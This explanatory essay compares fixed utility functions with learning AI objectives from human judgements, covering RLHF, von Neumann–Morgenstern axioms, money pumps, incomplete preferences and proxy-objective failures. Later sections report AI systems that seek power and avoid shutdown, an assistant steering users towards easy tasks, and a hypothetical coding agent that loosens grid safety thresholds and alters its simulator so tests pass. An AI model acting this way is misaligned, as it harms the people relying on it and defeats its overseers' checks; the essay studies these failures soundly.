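# Learning AI objectives from many human judgements, or fixing one utility function

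## What are the two ways of giving an AI its objective?

An AI system that chooses among actions needs a standard for ranking them, called its objective. A chess program's objective is simply to win the game, but nobody has managed to state one so briefly for an assistant that answers questions from the public. Two broad approaches compete. Designers can choose a single utility function in advance, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes, and build the system to aim for high numbers. Alternatively, they can collect many people's judgements about particular cases, train the system to act in ways those people would approve of, and correct it as the judgements change. The utility function is a concept from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices should fit together. Learning from judgements developed mostly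 in machine learning, as a practical approach for objectives that engineers could not write down.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether to stop taking a medicine. The assistant can answer directly (A), answer with a warning (B), or refer the user to a doctor (C). The developers show these answers to annotators, people whose judgements serve as training data. Of the annotators, 40% rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Each ranking is defensible. Annotators who put A first may think adults deserve plain information, while those who put it last may think a bare answer about medicine is the most dangerous. Those who chose C, A, B would rather send the user to a doctor, but think that if the assistant does answer, it should not obscure the answer with warnings. The developers must train a single assistant on all these conflicting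 rankings.

### Preferences and utility functions

Each annotator has a preference relation over the answers, which consists of her judgements about which answers are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines these judgements in terms of one comparison, "at least as preferable as". An annotator strictly prefers A to B if she finds A at least as preferable as B but not the other way round. She is indifferent between them if the comparison holds in both directions. If it holds in neither, she has not ranked the pair.

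Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. This is a stronger requirement than it looks, because people sometimes can't compare two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. More thought or information sometimes settles such a question, but sometimes the person has no common standard for comparing the options, and it stays unsettled. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If an annotator is exactly indifferent between answers A and B, a slight improvement to A, such as a clearer first sentence, should make her prefer it. If she can't compare a frank answer with a cautious one, the same improvement may still leave her without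 a preference.

Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A buyer choosing among three cars can violate this by comparing one pair on speed, another on safety and the third on looks, so that each car loses to one of the others.

For a finite set of options, a utility function that reproduces an agent's ranking exists if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive. If they are, we can give each option a number equal to how many options, itself included, it is at least as preferable as. An annotator with the ranking A, B, C then assigns 3, 2 and 1. By transitivity, a better option is at least as preferable as everything the worse option matches or beats, so its count is never lower. If it is strictly better, its count is higher because it also includes the option itself, which the worse option does not match. Conversely, any preferences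 that a utility function reproduces must be transitive, because "at least as large as" is transitive for numbers. They must also be complete, because the function would have to give an unranked pair either equal numbers, which would represent a tie, or unequal numbers, which would represent a preference.

The numbers 3, 2, 1 show only the order of the outcomes, so 300, 2, 1 would do as well. Order alone isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain, as a calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second average becomes 5 and the second gamble now looks better. To weigh risks, an agent needs a utility function in which the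 distances between numbers also mean something, and the usual way to find those distances is to ask about gambles. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4, because that is the lottery's expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The method assumes that the traveller's preferences over gambles obey some further axioms.

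Even these richer numbers do not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers can give identical answers to every question about the lottery even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Likewise, annotators' rankings do not show whether those who put A last mind a direct answer more or less than others mind a referral.

### From comparisons to behaviour

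Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Somebody has to supply the rule for assigning that reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg even if they cannot define one in terms of a robot's sensors. So the researchers showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. With about an hour of these comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

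Their method is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for language models. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions. They generate alternative answers to the same question, and annotators pick the better of two. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the chosen ones tend to score higher than the rejected ones. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. When a user later asks about the medicine, no annotator takes part, but the earlier judgements influence the answer through the changed parameters.

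### Three choices in one contrast

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. This describes where the objective comes from, but not what form it takes or whether anyone can revise it. Contrasting one fixed utility function with many human judgements conflates these three questions, which a designer can settle separately.

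A designer can write the objective or have a system learn it. Comparisons are one kind of evidence the system can learn from, and behaviour is another. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes what people do and infers a reward function that would explain it. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that learning still leaves the designer with moral choices, because someone must decide whose conduct or opinions go into the data, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. In the medicine case, the split of 40, 35 and 25 might differ between a pool of nurses and a pool of patients. The judgements also do not always come from a broad public. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and outsiders do not know how much of the data for the latest ones comes from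 humans rather than other AI models.

An objective need not be a single score to maximise. Gabriel lists alternatives from moral philosophy: an agent might aim to secure enough of certain goods for everyone and then stop, or it might treat rights as constraints, so that some acts stay forbidden however much total good they would do. For example, a developer could require that the assistant never tell a user to stop a prescribed medicine without mentioning the risks, and let it optimise only within that limit. The developer can write such a rule directly or base it on what annotators say they want, so choosing where an objective comes from does not determine its form.

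Standard RLHF gathers evidence from many people but reduces it to one score. Part of this narrowing happens before training starts. Christiano and colleagues let their judges mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip but left the incomparable pairs out of the database, so the reward function was never trained on them. Some later projects had annotators use an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which, Lambert notes, also removes ties. They then reduced the graded answers to a simple choice between the two options for training. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, trains the main model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it solves the same optimisation problem and so keeps the single scale.

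Both kinds of objective can be revised. In the 2017 experiments, humans compared the agent's behaviour while it trained, and the reward function adjusted to their latest comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting judgements during training improved the results and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Developers of language models usually work in rounds instead. Lambert describes contracts under which annotators deliver data in weekly batches, ideally about answers from the current family of models, and mentions that Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection. Once training ends, the objective stays the same until somebody trains the model again. Designers can also replace a hand-written utility function as long as they control the system. Nothing in the definition of a utility function makes it permanent, so it is fixed only if the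 people in charge decide not to change it or lose control of the system.

RLHF therefore lies between the two approaches. It has many judges and periodic corrections, as in learning from human judgements, but it uses a single number, as a fixed utility function does.

### Learning a function in order to maximise it

Ambitious value learning is a proposal that mixes the two ways more thoroughly. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes an AI system that contains an explicit utility function and maximises it. The function may come from a designer or from data. Ambitious value learning would get it from data, by inferring from human behaviour one utility function that captures what humans care about and giving that function to the system. A system that merely imitates people can at best do as well as they do, while one with the right function could do better, provided that it can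 tell people's aims from their mistakes. If a patient stops taking a medicine and falls ill, she may have cared more about the side effects than about the illness, or she may have misjudged the risk. Her behaviour fits both explanations, so a learner needs some assumption about human error to choose between them.

The essay assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and data, so it could even place a person in simulated worlds with false memories and watch what she does. No one proposes to build this. The assumption separates the problem of defining the behaviour people would want from the problem of computing it. The essay's author said the plan was to argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong aim, so the rest of the series, *Value Learning*, goes on to re-examine the case for using utility functions at all.

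Ambitious value learning and RLHF both fit a scoring rule to human evidence and then push behaviour towards high scores. They differ in how accurate the rule is assumed to be. Lambert treats the learned reward as at best a proxy for what people want, which is why developers add terms to the training that keep the model from moving too far from its starting point. An ambitious value learner would not need this limit if its utility function were correct, but would badly need it otherwise.

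### Is there one function to find?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, favours a synthesised utility function, which a procedure assembles from a person's scattered and partly conflicting preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the plan. The procedure starts from simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental picture the person had when making it. It sorts these by level, with preferences about preferences above preferences about the world, and combines them from the top down into one utility function over whole histories of the world. *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers extending this from one person to humanity by weighting each person's utilities by some measure of intensity, adding them up and maximising the sum. Rankings alone do not supply those weights. The piece raises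 a different objection, which is that many people's preferences concern how other people behave or what they experience, including which religious or cultural beliefs they hold. A plain sum would count a person's wish to control their neighbours' lives alongside the neighbours' own wishes.

Others doubt that there is one function to look for. Lambert considers it effectively impossible to capture complex human values directly in a single reward function, and gives this as the reason for collecting preference data. That reason fits a little awkwardly with the method, which turns the data into a single reward. Gabriel thinks it very unlikely that any current moral theory contains the whole truth, but his main argument would hold even if someone discovered one that did. Reasonable people would still disagree, nobody could persuade them all by evidence and reason alone, and an AI built on the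 true theory would impose it on those who rejected it. He would rather look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair.

In the discussion beneath the essay on ambitious value learning, one reader objected that a person given different life experiences would end up with different values, so no amount of simulation would uncover a complete and consistent function. The author agreed that anyone who takes this view should consider the search for the true human utility function doomed, along with every other scheme in which an AI optimises an expected utility. Another complaint was that people contradict themselves. The author replied that if all possible courses of action are ranked and the best is chosen, some utility function will make that course optimal. This is correct but doesn't help much, because the ranking has to exist before the function does. Each annotator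 in the medicine case can rank the three answers, but the assistant needs a single ranking and they have supplied three.

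## Why would an AI need consistent preferences?

The assistant could inherit the annotators' conflict. An engineer can build a system that prefers a direct answer to a warning, a warning to a referral, and a referral to a direct answer, and it will still reply to users. The usual argument against such a system combines a theorem from economics with a story about trading. The theorem gives the exact conditions under which a utility function can represent an agent's preferences. In the story, an agent violates one of those conditions and loses money as a result. Philosophers still disagree about the trading story, though nobody disputes the theorem.

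### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published the theorem in 1944, started from preferences over lotteries. A lottery in their sense is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is a lottery with only one prize. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists their four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the same conditions as for the annotators' rankings, except that they now apply to lotteries. The other two concern mixtures of lotteries:

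- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z), for any Z and any p above 0 and below 1.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

People break independence quite readily. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book that defends all four axioms, the example is someone who would rather have $1 million for certain than an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk leaving with nothing. She would also rather have a 1/3 chance of $3 million than a 2/3 chance of $1 million, since she may well leave with nothing either way. But these last two gambles are only the original options with a 1/3 chance of nothing mixed into each, and no utility function fits both choices. If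 nothing has utility 0, her choice of the certain million requires $1 million to have more than half the utility of $3 million, and her other choice requires it to have less than half. As for continuity, someone violates it if she prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would refuse any risk of death, however tiny, for the sake of the extra bar. (Most people will cross a road for one.)

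Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences obey the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and is indifferent when the expected utilities are equal. The traveller who liked Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam illustrates most of the proof. Continuity means that some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, is as good to her as Bangkok, and for her that chance was 3/4. If we offer her an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, independence means she won't mind if we replace Bangkok with the lottery she finds equally good. She then has a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Every lottery over the three cities reduces to some chance of Cardiff in this way, and she prefers whichever lottery reduces to the higher chance. That chance is the lottery's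 expected utility, which here is half of 3/4 plus half of 0, or 3/8.

The 3/4 came from the traveller, though, and the axioms would have allowed another fraction or a different favourite city. An AI that preferred its users ill rather than healthy could also satisfy all four. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the use of expected utility as the standard for AI partly because it constrains how preferences fit together but offers no way of reasoning about which ones to have. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent calculates anything, only that it chooses as if it did.

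### Paying to go round in a circle

None of the axioms mentions winning or losing, so a further argument has to connect them with anything an AI might care about. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens by asking why an AI would care which formalism academics happen to like. It answers that an agent whose choices fit no consistent utilities will at some point defeat its own purposes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, adds that if agents with intransitive preferences keep ending up poorer, the agents that survive competition may look like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way.

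Suppose an AI purchasing agent has the same preferences as the buyer who preferred car A to car B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A and has 100 in cash. A dealer offers it C in exchange for A and a fee of 1. The agent prefers C, so it accepts. The dealer then offers B for C, and finally A for B, each for another fee of 1. The agent accepts both trades because it prefers each new car to the one it has. It now owns A again but has only 97 in cash. If the dealer keeps repeating these trades, the agent will have 1 left after 33 rounds in total.

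The fee has to be small enough that the agent still prefers to make each trade when it has to pay. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who really prefers one thing to another would give up something, however little, to get it.

Gustafsson concedes that an agent with foresight can avoid this simple money pump. Suppose the agent knows that there will be exactly three offers. It can then reason backwards from the last one. Once it had B, it would pay to get A, so swapping C for B would eventually leave it with A and 97. It would rather have C and 99, so it takes C and declines the remaining offers. It has paid only for a car it prefers to its old one.

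Gustafsson has the dealer ask for money first. The agent starts with A and 100, and the dealer offers to go away for a payment of 1. If the agent refuses, he will offer B for A, free of charge, and if it refuses again, he will offer C for A. The agent would take C at the last offer, since it prefers C to A. Knowing this, it would accept B one step earlier, since it prefers B to C. Refusing to pay now therefore means ending up with B, and the agent prefers A to B even after the fee. Its foresight thus leads it to pay, leaving it with A and 99, when it could have kept A and 100 by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson calculates that with a long enough series of such offers, the payment could exceed a million dollars.

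### Are there coherence theorems?

The money-pump argument against cyclic preferences does not establish all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Writers on AI safety have often filled this gap by citing "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent either maximises expected utility or follows a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have followed. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the axioms to a utility function, but it does not show that violating them leads to losses. Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, does not show this either.

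Dutch book arguments show that inconsistent beliefs can lead to a sure loss. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance, and no rain a 60% chance too, should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. She spends 1.20 and collects 1. This is a good reason to make her probabilities add up, but it doesn't constrain what she wants. The complete class theorem comes closer to justifying consistent preferences. Under this theorem, a policy is undominated, meaning that no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probabilities that give every circumstance a positive chance. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

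Gustafsson's book is the most thorough attempt to supply the missing arguments. He offers money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity he has only what he describes as almost a money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed sum to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. This looks foolish, but it isn't a certain loss. His arguments for full transitivity, continuity and the version of independence the theorem needs also assume completeness, although his argument against cycles does not. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms.

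### Trading between things one cannot rank

Thornley imagines an agent that can't compare a Fabergé egg with its long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to the egg or taken away. Suppose the agent holds the egg (A) and someone offers it the album (B) in exchange. It has no reason to refuse, because it doesn't prefer the egg. The same person then offers to take back the album and return the egg less a dollar (A-minus). The agent can't rank those two either, so again it has no reason to refuse. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with A-minus, which it ranks below the egg it started with.

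Unlike the car buyer, this agent doesn't have to lose, because it could decline either trade without going against any of its preferences. But accepting both trades, and so losing, would also be consistent with them.

An obvious defence is for the agent to keep what it has unless it is offered something strictly better. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, once wrote that there was nothing inherently wrong with an agent that always keeps whichever pizza topping it already has. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell take this back and claim that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy. For example, suppose that any agent that trades the egg for the album can then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. An agent that refuses to give up the egg misses the dollar.

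Thornley's defence is that the agent remembers the options it has turned down and never chooses anything it ranks below one of them. If it has traded the egg for the album, it won't then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, because that is worse than the egg it gave up. Refusing this trade doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

Thornley argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided that the agent knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could do harm only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left the agent with Z, which is worse than Y. But then Y and Z would both be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned X down. The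 same policy would make the car buyer act against its preferences. After refusing first to pay the dealer and then to take B, it would have to refuse C as well, because C is worse than B, and keep A although it prefers C to A.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea into a formal rule about whole plans. The agent may pick any currently acceptable plan unless, at some earlier point, that plan was strictly worse than another currently acceptable one. He proves that an agent with this rule neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, so it would not keep the plain egg when it could get the egg plus a dollar. The proof covers cases where chance events occur between choices, and it doesn't require full transitivity, only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict one.

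One objection is that such an agent no longer has incomplete preferences in any sense that matters, because once it has swapped the egg for the album, it will always refuse the egg minus a dollar, just as if it ranked the album higher. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off for the water. He also considers agents that face choices they didn't foresee. If no new options appear, the gaps in their preferences never close in practice, and if new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps can close. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule merely moves all of this completion to the start, when the agent picks its plan.

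### Should past offers matter?

Gustafsson's earlier book discusses nearly the same policy as Thornley's, a requirement to follow a plan for as long as you don't prefer to abandon it. He can't see what would be irrational about abandoning it. When the agent holds the album and is offered the egg less a dollar, the original egg is gone whatever the agent does next. That is a sunk cost, and in his view only the options still open should affect the choice, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability.

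If past offers don't count, Gustafsson can build a pump that leaves the agent no way out. It works on a cautious agent, one that avoids any step that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better. The agent holds the egg, and a stranger has up to four offers to make, one after another:

1. Pay $1, keep the egg, and the stranger leaves.
2. Pay $2, keep the egg, and the stranger leaves.
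3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album less a dollar.

The agent could keep the egg for free by refusing all four offers, but it reasons backwards from the last one. At the fourth offer, it can't rank the egg against the album less a dollar, so it might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the album less a dollar, which is worse than the album, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the album. So it would take the album at the third offer. Its choice at the second offer is then between the egg less $2 and the album. It can't rank these either, so it might pay the $2. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $2 and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg less $1, so it pays the stranger a dollar to leave.

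An agent with Thornley's policy would keep its dollar, because it would never take the egg less $2 after turning down the egg less $1, or the album less $1 after turning down the album. Refusing the first offer is then safe. Gustafsson may still be right that rationality does not require an agent to behave this way. But Thornley wants to know how capable AI systems will behave, and a designer who wants a system with incomplete preferences can have it remember what it has turned down without leaving it worse off by its own standards. A system that loses money whenever it forgets might also learn to remember. So the pump fails as a reason to expect complete preferences in advanced AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think the success of such policies counts against Gustafsson's principle itself.

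Incomplete preferences do cause other problems. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers the intuitive principle that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer at least one of its possible prizes to at least one of the other's. He shows that with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options, this principle conflicts with independence. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that orthodox decision theory offers no guidance to agents who can't compare two goods, although people are often in that position. Designers would also need to replace the single utility function, typically with a set of utility functions, as Nau (2006) shows in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*.

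Current practice often assumes that preferences are complete without arguing for it. If annotators have to pick one of two answers, the data records a preference even when they couldn't compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls alignment procedures flawed from the start for this reason. A reward model then gives every answer a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive whatever the annotators thought. Whether the trained assistant's own choices fit such a ranking is a separate question that needs to be tested by experiment.

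### Is coherence too cheap, or too expensive?

Even perfect coherence might tell us little about an agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that utility maximisation can describe many kinds of behaviour, including that of an "agent" that does nothing at all. A utility function can do this by assigning 1 to the exact history that the agent brings about and 0 to every other. The car buyer is then coherent too, because owning car A after three paid swaps is a different outcome from owning car A all along, and the agent counts as preferring it.

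Gustafsson blocks the recipe with a rule for telling outcomes apart. Two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and he thinks it irrational to care for its own sake about whether one has lost money to a pump. The rule works, but it depends on a view about which differences an agent may reasonably care about, which the axioms don't supply. Coherence therefore rules things out only after somebody has fixed a list of outcomes, such as money, cars or patients' health. The purchasing agent's owner can easily fix such a list, because the agent lost her money.

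Coherence over a rich list of outcomes may take too much computing. Suppose an agent furnishes an office from a catalogue of 50 items and can take or leave each one. There are 2 to the power of 50 possible orders, over a million billion. If the value of each item doesn't depend on the others, the agent can decide item by item and finish in 50 steps. If the value of the printer depends on the desk, the paper and the number of chairs, there may be no shortcut. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proved that an agent whose choices are both feasible to compute and consistent with expected utility must behave as if it used choice bracketing, which means splitting a large decision into smaller ones and treating them separately. In his *Research statement*, he explains that maximising expected utility is intractable unless the utility function has a strong separability property,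 as in the office example when the items' values are independent. He also shows that an agent with limited computing power can be objectively better off using rules of thumb that an observer would consider irrational.

Gustafsson's defence of completeness does not address this difficulty. He compares a complete agent to a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but has a method for finding it. Camara shows that for many objectives no method would finish in a reasonable time, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that certain hard problems have no fast solution. *Math for AI safety* lists unbounded computing as a serious drawback of the classical picture. At best, a real system can be coherent on parts of its task and roughly coherent on the rest. The dealer can still exploit any remaining cycles, but finding and removing all of them might cost more than the agent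 would lose to him.

A stranger objection is that an incoherent agent may have no reason of its own to become coherent. We see the car buyer losing money, but by its own preferences it has made three improvements, each at an acceptable price. It could decide that the swaps were bad because they cost it 3, or that the 3 was well spent because it liked the swaps, and its preferences don't favour either conclusion. A small incoherence can also spread. An agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, won't mind trading $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, so in effect it values $1 and $2 equally. With enough indifferences like these, it values nearly everything equally, so by its values becoming more coherent is no better than becoming less so.

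This seems right about the agent's own motives, and it should worry anyone who expects a machine to make its values consistent out of self-interest. But the pressure can come from outside, because the company that owns the purchasing agent doesn't share its cyclic preferences and will retrain or replace it. The company would still have to decide which preference to change. Reversing any one of the three breaks the cycle, and the new ranking is A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B, depending on which one the company reverses. These are the same three rankings that the annotators gave in the medicine case, and consistency is no reason to choose one over the others.

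### What coherence buys

If an agent's preferences contain no cycles over the things its owner cares about, no dealer can take its money through a series of trades that leaves it where it started. This protects the agent only against that kind of guaranteed loss. It can still lose a gamble or pursue a terrible aim efficiently. Gustafsson also assumes that the agent's preferences stay constant, and an agent that changes its mind between trades can lose money in other ways.

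Coherence also makes an agent predictable to anyone who knows its utility function. From the traveller's 3/4, we can work out that she will choose Bangkok over a gamble with a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam, but will give Bangkok up if the chance of Cardiff rises to 80%. We can't work out anything comparable for the egg and the album. But if we know only that an agent has some utility function, we can predict very little. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, which Harris summarises, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that three claims are false: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise it.

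Consistent preferences may benefit theorists most, because they can prove things about utility functions that they could not prove about a collection of habits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite results showing that maximisers of a wide range of utility functions seek power over their environment and avoid being shut down. How much these proofs reveal about real systems is open to dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that one of the best known, by Turner and colleagues, concerns what happens under most ways of rearranging an agent's values. From that, we learn little about how an agent will behave with the values it actually has.

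Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that has a separate reward for each task a user sets and maximises the total over time. Within each task, it does what the user asked. But its utility function ranks whole histories of tasks. If an easy request earns a reward of 10 and a hard one earns 2, five easy requests total 50 and five hard ones total 10, so the assistant has a reason to steer the user towards easy requests. It would have no such reason if it had no preference between a history of easy requests and a history of hard ones.

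## What goes wrong when one utility function is written down and fixed?

People may object to fixing a single utility function for either of two reasons. They may expect the designers to make mistakes that a better function would fix, such as leaving out something people value. Or they may think no function would be acceptable, however long the designers worked on it. Theorems and experiments show the effects of mistakes in the function, while the argument that no function is acceptable comes mostly from moral philosophy.

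### What happens to the thing left out

Suppose a clinic has 100 staff hours a week to divide between treating patients (x) and cleaning equipment (y). Its true utility is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before, and spending almost no time on either task is disastrous. The designers of a scheduling system count only the hours spent on patients, so the system's utility function is x. This is a proxy, an objective that stands in for what people want.

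| Treatment hours (x) | Cleaning hours (y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | -4.61 |

If the clinic starts with only 10 hours of treatment, the system improves things at first, and anyone checking the results then would think treatment hours were a good measure. After the even split, each further hour of treatment lowers true utility. Going from 99 hours to 99.99 raises the system's score by 1% but lowers true utility by 4.6 units. As y approaches 0, true utility falls without limit.

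*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. People prefer more of every attribute, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum value. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by moving resources from an omitted attribute, such as cleaning hours, to one in its objective, such as treatment.

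Reaching the floor need not be terrible. If the law required 10 hours of cleaning, the clinic would end up at 90 and 10, with the same true utility it started with. The main theorem therefore requires the floor of an omitted attribute to be low enough. It also requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under these conditions, for any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that the robot will push people's utility below that level, whatever algorithm it uses.

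Diminishing returns like the clinic's satisfy the compactness condition, given some further assumptions about how the attributes combine. Without diminishing returns, the harm may not occur. If the clinic's true utility were x + y, an extra hour of treatment would fully make up for a lost hour of cleaning, so ignoring cleaning would do no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only two of these into the objective. Whichever two they choose, the system eventually leaves them worse off than when it started.

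The theorem assumes that nobody updates the objective and that the robot never stops optimising it. The paper also studies what happens when either assumption is relaxed. If the robot has to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain on its objective is a real gain, but someone has to make it do this for a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. In the clinic, holding cleaning at 90 hours would also leave no hours to reallocate.

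Alternatively, people can replace the objective at regular intervals. This isn't guaranteed to work if the robot is wasteful, because it might give up a huge amount of cleaning for a tiny gain in treatment before anyone can react. If it wastes nothing, they can have it work on whichever attributes currently give the most utility for the resources used. With 10 hours of treatment and 90 of cleaning, moving an hour to treatment adds about 1/10 to utility and subtracts about 1/90, so x is a good objective for now, but it becomes ruinous if no one changes it once the hours are evenly split. The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up and doesn't stop them from changing its objective.

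### How bad can it get?

An agent can fall short of the best possible result without doing harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) suggest comparing the agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. The clinic started at 6.80, so a scheduler that takes it to 7.00 has helped, although 7.82 was possible, and one that takes it to 6.70 has done harm. A robot that knocks over a vase has also done harm, but nobody would call that a catastrophe, so they measure degree by adding a second point of comparison, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. An agent's performance is more catastrophic the closer it brings the world to that value, undoing the benefits of past human activity.

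The same three researchers argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues any fixed objective that scores outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective is based on the number of outages and the results of simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so the code still passes its tests. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

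Marklund and colleagues' theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. We can work it out for their simplest case. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the agent can bring about only one outcome in a million, the designers can't know which, and we want at least an even chance of a safe result. The objective must then contain about 4 bits of information for each of a million contingencies, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect the amount to be prohibitive because they think a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them.

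The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about another. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Real reward models presumably fall somewhere in between. The theorem explains why patching one failure at a time may not work, but it doesn't establish how much information a real system would need.

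The danger in this model comes from the agent's competence. An agent acting at random would probably fail to get any code accepted, let alone black out a city. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, an agent can improve on the starting point by optimising even an objective that contains very little information, if it does so only gently.

### Learned rewards fail in the same way

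These results apply to learned objectives as well as written ones. If developers optimise against a reward model hard enough, its scores can rise while the quality people care about falls, which is called over-optimisation.

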